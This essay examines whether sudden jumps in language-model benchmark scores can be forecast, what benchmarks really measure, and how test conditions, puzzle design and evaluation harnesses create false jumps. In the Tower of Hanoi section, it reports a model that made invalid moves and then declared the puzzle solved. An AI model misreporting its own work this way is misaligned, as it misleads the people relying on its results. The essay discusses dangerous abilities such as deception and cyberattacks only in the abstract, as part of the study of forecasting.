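Snell and colleagues attempted the harder problem of predicting a jump from models that all still scored near the floor. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. As in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, this let weaker models rise above chance, and Snell and colleagues used this shift to forecast the jump. They did not rely on a smoother metric, partly because MMLU and CommonsenseQA still showed jumps in their experiments when answers were scored by the probability the model gave the right one.

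They described a score with a flat line and a sloping line that meet at an elbow:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss on its general training text, B is the score on the flat part, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning on more examples moves E towards weaker models. With D as the number of examples, they modelled the movement as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

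To predict E for a model without fine-tuning, they fitted this curve to models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. They then extended it down to the few worked examples that testers normally put in the prompt.

The experiment used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fit used only saved copies of the smallest model, because it stayed near the floor on all four benchmarks, while the two larger models rose above the floor during training. The predicted elbow was within 0.1 nats of the true one on every benchmark (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

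Snell and colleagues then removed the best copies of the small model to see how far ahead the prediction would have worked. Measured in training compute, it worked up to 4.3 times ahead on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one attempt between two successful ones narrowly failed.

The GSM8K result comes closest to meeting Wei's challenge, because that benchmark uses exact match. But the method predicts the loss at which a rise begins, so a forecaster still has to work out which model will reach that loss. It also isn't designed to predict how high the score will go.

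The tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous, as the researchers' forecast for APPS shows. APPS is a difficult programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. The researchers predicted that scores would begin to rise at a loss 0.15 nats below that model's, which they estimated would take a LLaMA 2 with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Lowering the loss by 0.15 nats would therefore require a model more than four times as large, and the tolerance is two thirds of that reduction. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 of that size.

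### How often the trend holds

All these methods need a regular relationship between loss and score, and researchers tend to demonstrate them on benchmarks that have one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see whether accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. It did on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy, or improved suddenly.

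The 39% measures how well one family of curves fits, so it isn't the share of tasks on which forecasting can work. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden breakthrough as a failure even if an S-curve would describe it, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues' HellaSwag forecast shows that an S-curve can work if the small models' scores have already started to rise. Counting a task as a failure is fair when they haven't.

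The trends also depended on the details of the experiment. For CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to reach good scores at a higher loss than models trained on another. The order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on code instead of web text. They also compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, a set of models released by Magnusson and colleagues in 2025, on the ten tasks common to both. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean trend in the other, possibly because one group had used fewer answer options. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in DataDecide, but those models covered too narrow a range of loss to show one.

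Better experiments might make more tasks predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that a power law in the loss holds even for models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't see the law, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. This helps with the first forecasting step, predicting the loss. For the second, from loss to ability, they rely on a regularity similar to Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal losses tend to get equal scores. They add that it may still be hard to know in advance which abilities a given loss will bring.

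### Ranking models without predicting their scores

Developers often need to know only which of two options is better. DataDecide's models let researchers test that kind of forecast. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 collections of text, then tested whether the small models' results put the collections in the same order as the results of models with a billion parameters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probabilities small models gave to answers could predict the ranking with 0.01% of the larger model's compute.

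Patel and colleagues improved on this with a different surrogate. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most probable, or how uncertain the model was. They combine ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to produce 80 metrics. These metrics are usable even for a model that scores at chance, because the model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The best metric for DataDecide ranked more than 85% of pairs of text collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the collections equally well by the small models' benchmark scores took around 10,000 times as much compute as using the metric.

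These are very long extrapolations, but they predict only how models will rank. A developer can learn from them that one collection of text will produce a better model than another and still not know whether either model will solve half of the problems or none.

Patel and colleagues also forecast actual scores. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. Forecasts from their metrics were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from general loss and 5.5 for one from compute alone. On MMLU, the forecast from their metrics was off by 0.1 points.

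The average combines mixed results. On five of the ten benchmarks, one of the two simpler methods did better than the new one. On ARC Easy, the new method missed by 4.9 points and the loss-based forecast by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, the new method missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. None of the 80 metrics was best on every benchmark, so the researchers used the early part of training to choose one for each.

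Patel and colleagues say that they have shown this kind of extrapolation for only one model, in a single training run. A run with another seed might have gone differently. They found that their metrics followed smooth curves on six hard reasoning benchmarks as compute increased about fourfold, but they haven't yet forecast accuracy on such benchmarks. Models are most likely to score near zero for a long time on these tests, and a forecast would be most useful there.

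### Warning of dangerous abilities

The dispute over jumps drew public concern partly because of what a sudden ability might do. In 2023, more than 1,000 people from the technology industry signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause and warned of unpredictable models "with emergent capabilities". Schaeffer found his own results reassuring. He said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that artificial general intelligence may have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." This goes further than the paper he wrote with his colleagues, in which they allowed that language models may have emergent abilities.

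Snell and colleagues disagree, arguing that in many settings that matter for policy, the relevant score may be all-or-nothing by nature, so a smooth substitute isn't enough. Their examples of dangerous abilities include deceiving people, helping with biological weapons and writing malicious software. Some of these do little harm if the model only partly succeeds.

The forecasting results support one of Schaeffer's claims, that models improve measurably before their scores change and that a tester with the right metric can see the improvement. In AISI's simulated network attack, for example, any observer should have been able to tell from the average number of steps completed that a complete attack was realistically possible.

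It is much easier to see that a model is improving than to predict when the improvement will matter. Suppose forecasters predict that a model will be 95% reliable on each step of a 32-step attack, and they are right to within 2 percentage points. If errors are independent, the model's chance of completing the attack is 10% at a reliability of 93% and 38% at 97%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the true range would be wider.

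The forecasting record is also weakest when no small model has begun to succeed, which is the situation Schaeffer's claim is about. Forecasts in that situation have been shown to work only up to about two to four times the small models' compute, compared with 200 or even 1,000 times when the small models had already begun to succeed. A range of two to four times would not have covered the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, which were trained on the same amount of text and differed 13-fold in compute. Snell and colleagues also needed training examples for each task to make their forecasts.

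But the same results suggest that all-or-nothing scores can be forecast to some extent. The start of the rise on GSM8K was predictable from models that got fewer than 3% of problems right. A rough forecast may also be enough for a warning. A government deciding when to prepare for an ability can act on a forecast that it will appear somewhere between 250 and 500 billion parameters, though a developer might find that range too wide for planning a product.

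The all-or-nothing score can understate the danger if testers measure it on a single attempt. An attacker who can try ten times without being caught would succeed at least once 64% of the time at the lower reliability in the example above, and 99% of the time at the higher. Even a forecaster who expects a single attempt to succeed 10% of the time, rather than 38%, therefore has reason to worry about that attacker. Fine-tuning made weaker models succeed at tasks in Snell and colleagues' experiments, so someone able to train a model further might obtain a dangerous ability before ordinary prompting reveals it.

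Every forecast described here began with a test that already existed. Wei observed in 2023 that nobody knows the full range of abilities that have emerged, because nobody has tested models on all possible tasks. Before anyone can measure an ability with a smooth metric, someone must think of that ability and write down what a correct answer looks like. Patel and colleagues' method also requires an expert to write out a whole solution. Researchers can measure general loss without this preparation, but they can't tell from a fall in general loss which new task a model is about to master.

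## When a score stands for the ability it names

Writing questions and correct answers is enough to make a test, but not enough to show that it measures the ability in its title. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. They cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have no true value to compare a score with. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what developers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

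A construct is an attribute that a psychologist assumes people have and that shows in their answers. For a language model, "mathematical reasoning" is a construct, but the share of a benchmark's problems that the model gets right is not. A claim about that share requires only that the answers be marked carefully.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted developers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. In their example, a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 16%. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores must come from something else. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, which tentatively suggests that creativity accounts for at least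 36% of the variation. Creativity's share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

### Four checks on one mathematics benchmark

GSM8K's developers describe it as a set of grade-school problems that need only basic arithmetic, and as a way to probe informal reasoning in language models. The second claim is much broader, and a high score could be evidence that a model can solve grade-school problems without being evidence that it can reason informally in general.

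A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of what the ability covers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. GSM8K would be a very poor sample of all mathematics. Narrow content can produce a jump in scores. If mathematics had ten topics and each new model mastered one more, a test covering all ten equally would rise by 10 points per model, while a test of one topic would stay at 0% until a model mastered that topic, then jump to 100% and stay there.

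Criterion validity concerns whether a score predicts something outside the test that people care about, such as how often a model gives pupils correct help with their homework. Cronbach and Meehl call it predictive validity if the outcome comes later and concurrent validity if testers measure the score and the outcome at about the same time. Suppose a model usually finds the right number but states it in a form that GSM8K's marking program rejects. If its successor differs only in stating answers in the accepted form, the score jumps, but pupils get the same help as before.

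The other two checks, which psychologists named in 1959, compare a test with other tests. Convergent validity requires tests of the same ability to agree. A model that does well on GSM8K should also do well on new problems of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models have scored significantly lower on such problems, probably because GSM8K's questions had leaked into their training data. A leak could make the score jump on GSM8K alone. But when two tests disagree, Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault could lie in either test or in the assumption that both measure the same ability.

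Discriminant validity requires a test to agree less closely with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks whose scores are no more closely related to each other than to scores on geography or history trivia. Both might measure some general ability to do well on benchmarks. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that scores on mathematical tasks can depend on how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. If GSM8K scores depend heavily on a factor other than mathematical ability, a sudden change in that factor can make the scores jump.

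### A second skill that arrives late

Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people take a test. If students often fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score doesn't necessarily mean they are bad at mathematics. They also mention a Navy aptitude test that turned out to require both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. GSM8K also requires two abilities, since its developers attribute its difficulty to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning.

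Suppose a model solves a word problem only if it understands the text and can also do the mathematics. If success at one is independent of success at the other, then

score = share of problems understood × share with mathematics the model can do

Here are five invented models whose mathematics improves by the same amount each time.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
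| Mathematics the model can do | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Problems it understands | 5% | 5% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Score | 2% | 2.5% | 6% | 63% | 76% |

The score leaps by 57 points between models 3 and 4. If understanding had stayed at 10%, the score would have risen by only 1 point. As with models that haven't learned to use answer letters, a continuous metric might leap too, and testing the skills separately would expose the cause. If the models were given equations instead of stories, their scores would rise steadily from 40% to 80%.

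This does not explain why the second skill appeared suddenly. If understanding had risen from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and then 95%, the scores would have been 8%, 20%, 36%, 56% and 76%, with no jump.

But a second skill can also cause a jump when it grows gradually, if every item requires about the same level of it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities. They predict that it will fail an item that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, however strong the others are. If every problem in a benchmark demands level 4 in reading, a model whose reading slowly improves from 3.5 to 4.5 may start solving many of them at once. This is the same effect as clustered item difficulty, but the difficulty is in a skill the benchmark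 isn't named after.

Cronbach and Meehl cite an older discussion of coaching that offers another check. A test is a good measure of what pupils can do at school if coaching that raises their scores also improves their schoolwork, and a poor one if only the scores rise. By this standard, the sensitivity of MMLU scores to practice with answer letters counts against treating them as a pure measure of knowledge.

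### How developers define what they measure

Wallach and colleagues argue that testing generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists have long faced with concepts such as democracy and ideology. They describe four levels, adapted from political science. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. Measurement instruments, such as questions and marking rules, apply this definition, and using them produces the fourth level, the measurements.

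AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments without explicitly defining what they want to measure. The paper introducing MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, refers to problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Both benchmarks supposedly measure mathematical reasoning, but scores can jump on one without jumping on the other. An explicit definition would let mathematicians and teachers debate what the term should cover without having to inspect the marking code. Wallach and colleagues support their case with examples, which show how validity can fail but not how often it does.

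Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

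Of these articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. About 61% of the definitions described an ability with several parts, so weakness in one part could lower the overall score. Exact match was a metric in 81.3% of the articles and the only metric in 40.7%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

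These figures describe only what the articles reported, so an article without a statistical test may still reach a correct conclusion. The coding also involved judgement, and two people reviewing the same article agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as everything published since 2024.

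The review ends with eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also prepare for leaked questions, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and reasoning each problem requires. They also suggest letting models answer with an expression that the marking program evaluates, so that arithmetic errors don't count as failures of reasoning. Their example of unrepresentative items is AIME, the school competition. Its problems use convenient numbers because contestants can't use calculators, so a good score doesn't predict performance on larger numbers.

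### Separating ability from model size

With enough scores from enough models, researchers can look for convergent and discriminant patterns statistically. The usual tool is factor analysis, which explains many test scores with a few hidden abilities:

score on a task = sum of (loading × ability) + error

A loading is the weight of one ability in one task. The error term absorbs peculiarities of the task, such as confusing instructions. In people this often works well, but larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, so what looks like a general ability may partly reflect size. Kearns therefore adds a second equation, in which N is the number of parameters:

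ability = weight × log N + remainder

Kearns calls the combination a structured capabilities model. It also assumes that scores rise from the level of guessing along an S-shaped curve as abilities increase. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-Bench tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater.

A plain factor analysis found one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by model size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. Adding size improved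 two measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the fit slightly worse.

Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores. In each round, Kearns hid one task, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to predict the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for a scaling law based on model size alone. The closest competing method, an earlier one called observational scaling laws, had an error of 1.47. It also compresses many scores into a few numbers but does not account for measurement error. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events.

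The three main factors rose at different model sizes. The factor linked to counting objects and reading simple tables rose early, the one linked to logical deduction and sarcasm rose later, and the one linked to keeping track of several changes appeared mostly in the largest models. The later factors also rose more steeply. Scores on a benchmark that needs both an early skill and a late one would therefore stay low until the late one developed. This fits the two-skill explanation but doesn't independently confirm it, because Kearns inferred the factors from benchmark scores and interpreted them afterwards.

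### Rating items by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science, instead of inferring abilities from patterns across many models. Each rubric describes levels from 0, where an item doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks with these rubrics. As a check, five people agreed on levels for a sample of items, and the average correlation between their levels and GPT-4o's was 0.86.

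Knowing the demands lets researchers estimate a model's abilities without reference to any other model. For each level of a demand, the researchers keep only items on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the items used for that estimate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many copies of the hardest items would reduce this success rate to below 40% without changing the ability estimate.

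An ability profile is the set of 18 estimates for one model. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models that write out their reasoning were better at quantitative and logical problems and at identifying relevant information.

The ratings also show that a set of civil service examination questions, supposedly a test of logical reasoning, depends considerably on several other abilities. Some benchmarks of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that their scores can't register improvement outside it.

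One of the rubrics rates volume, the time a competent person would need to complete the item. Rating volume separately helps distinguish the effect of scoring long answers as all-or-nothing from a real need for more skill.

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict success on single items from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They report AUROC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen solved item above a randomly chosen failed one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

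These results show that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty. They don't prove that the rubrics measure 18 separate abilities, because many of the ratings rise and fall together. GPT-4o may partly be rating overall difficulty, giving hard items high ratings on several scales.

### Whether prediction is enough

Many users of a benchmark may not care about constructs. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can arrange blocks, but uses a block test because it predicts something that matters to the business. They quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Wallach and colleagues have heard a more casual version of this view from people who say that current AI evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer enough now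 that people use AI systems in more and more settings.

Anastasi's position has strengths. A company can count how many invoices a model processes correctly even if researchers never agree on what reasoning is. Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts from small models also succeeded on several benchmarks, though no one had settled what those benchmarks measure.

Cronbach and Meehl answer that people who use tests often need predictions about situations in which nobody has yet checked the test against results. A counsellor who knows only that a test predicts sweaty palms after a failed exam can't say much about how a student will cope with a new job. The outcome used to check a test may also be no better a measure than the test itself. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but scientists now trust the thermometer over touch. Similarly, users'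 ratings of a model's helpfulness are an imperfect standard for judging a benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues partly tested the counsellor argument. They compared their predictions, which used ratings of what each question demands, with those of a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text alone. On familiar tasks, both methods had an AUROC of 0.84. On new tasks, the rating-based method scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79, and on new benchmarks the fine-tuned model's performance dropped much more sharply. Knowing what questions demand therefore improved the ranking only for unfamiliar questions. This supports Cronbach and Meehl, although the gain on new tasks was small.

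Jumps are especially a problem for someone who relies only on past correlations. Suppose one company gives the five invented models equations to solve, and another gives them customers' questions in words. Between models 3 and 4, the first company's success rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the second's from 6% to 63%. For the second company, the benchmark is an excellent guide and the jump is real, whichever skill caused it. The first company's success rate had earlier risen 20 points while the benchmark score rose 4, so when the score jumps 57 points, the company would expect far more than the 10-point gain it gets. Either company could avoid the problem by testing each new model on the company's own tasks, but it would then be relying on that test instead of the benchmark.

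## Test conditions, faulty items and leaked answers

A test of the right ability can still produce a false jump. Testers may give one model better conditions than another, the marking program may reject correct answers, or a model's training data may include the answers. Switching to a smoother metric doesn't fix any of these problems.

### A sudden collapse on puzzles

The best-known dispute about test conditions concerns a sudden fall in scores as items get harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The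 models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

Accuracy fell gradually as the researchers added disks, then collapsed to nearly zero at a number of disks that varied by model. The collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their 64,000-token limit. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving skills and that their reasoning has a fundamental limit.

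*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the test conditions instead. It mainly objected that some puzzles had no solution, that the models' output limits were too short for their answers, and that the test should not have asked for a list of moves.

### Puzzles without a solution

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues tested six or more pairs and counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

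They dropped these puzzles from a revised version of the paper, but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. The objection therefore invalidates the results for the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain the collapse, which begins at smaller, solvable ones.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model had little trouble with boats for two or four people, even with 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and scores plotted against it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well a model reasons. Gemini also had little trouble with the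 three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed, so not all reasoning models fail it.

### Room for the answer

Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A full solution for 12 disks would take about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks for this reason. But a full solution for eight disks would take only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size.

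Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early may explain some failures, but the moves listed before the stop should still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that errors on the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. It made 22 correct moves, placed disk 5 on top of disk 3, made invalid moves for another 40 steps, and reported the puzzle solved at move 63 of 127.

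Later tests also suggest that the output limit was not the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no answer hit a limit of 30,000 tokens on puzzles of up to eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

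A tight output limit can produce a false collapse in scores. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), with answers limited to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on problems with a familiar logical operator and 44% on problems with an unfamiliar one. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its score on the unfamiliar operator rose to 100%. The model presumably wrote more before answering those problems, so the tighter limit lowered only that score.

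### Small errors and long solutions

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small error rate is enough to cause a collapse. The table compares two ways this could happen.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
| Solved if each move has an independent 99.5% chance of being right | 86% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
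| Solved if errors build up | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% | 1.5% |

The third row uses the power-of-L formula, which Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found to fit real errors poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention accumulate over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula depends on the length of the task, c, on a noise rate, r, and on the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it simplifies to

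accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

The last row of the table uses this version, with r set so that the model solves 98% of six-disk puzzles. Accuracy stays high for longer than with independent errors and then drops faster, which looks even more like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks and three models with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, so the fit is only moderate evidence for their mechanism. But the formula does show that accuracy can collapse even if there is no problem size at which reasoning suddenly stops working.

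Shojaee and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against a simple build-up of errors. First, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they made it always choose its most probable token. This rules out unlucky random choices as the cause, but the model could still make errors by ranking the wrong token first. Second, with ten disks, the first error usually comes within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. A constant error rate would also produce early errors. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, half of its attempts go wrong within about 140 moves, however long the solution is. A constant rate fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results less well, since the model's first error came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

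The number of attempts also matters. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and collapsed at nine disks, which take 511. If errors were independent, the eight-disk rate would imply a success rate of about 3% at nine disks, and the chance of 25 attempts all failing would be more than 40%.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen's last objection is that models can solve much larger puzzles in another format. He asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself, much as a mathematics teacher may ask students to integrate by hand.

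Both sides are right, but about different abilities. Asking for a program better tests whether a model can get a large Hanoi puzzle solved, while asking for a move list better tests whether it can follow a long procedure without aids. But Shojaee and colleagues' broad conclusion about general problem-solving needs evidence about more than the second ability.

Newer models show the same divide on a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a logical formula one term at a time. Each prompt gave the earlier terms and 32 new examples, and the model had to name the next term. A guess would be right once in 220 attempts. With 15 earlier terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 earlier terms, each solved 3 out of 100 without tools. When they could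 write and run code, GPT solved all 50 problems and Claude solved 49. With 255 earlier terms, GPT solved 1 out of 100 without code and Claude solved none. With code, GPT solved 44 out of 50 and Claude solved 49, counting four server errors as failures.

Someone who tested an older model without code and a newer one with it could therefore report a jump of more than 90 points that came entirely from the tool. Dividing a task can have a similar effect. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that breaks the work into small steps for separate model calls and completes more than a million steps without a mistake, which is about the number needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

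### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

In 2026, one model received two very different scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that people can solve every game. The best AI score at release was 0.5%.

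Each game has several levels, and finishing one isn't enough for full marks. If h is the number of actions a typical successful person needs and a is the number the AI takes, then

level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and h/a)²

Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency. Testers also stop the AI once it has used five times the human number of actions. The table shows how four hypothetical models would score under this rule and two milder ones. All four could finish a level given enough time.

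| Actions compared with a person | 6 times | 4 times | 2 times | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for finishing, with no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Score in proportion to efficiency | 17% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | 0% | 6% | 25% | 100% |

The last step adds 75 points under ARC-AGI-3's rule and 50 under the proportional one. The foundation chose the square because it thought half marks would be too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the rule counts only actions in the game, not reasoning. A model can therefore raise its score by thinking longer before each move.

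Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last one third. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing only the first four of five earns at most 67%. The paper is inconsistent about the bonus for beating the human baseline. Its text limits a level's score to 115%, but the formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132%. Because no game can score above 100%, the difference affects only how much levels completed very efficiently can make up for inefficient ones.

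### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model during a test. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

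| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At high effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 45 points, as much as the gap between the lowest and highest scores in the Standard column. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score. The adapter's best score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard score.

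OpenAI announced the 99.9% at launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared it with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Under equal conditions, the best scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. Finding out how much of the other 37 points is due to Astra would require testing Sol in the adapter too.

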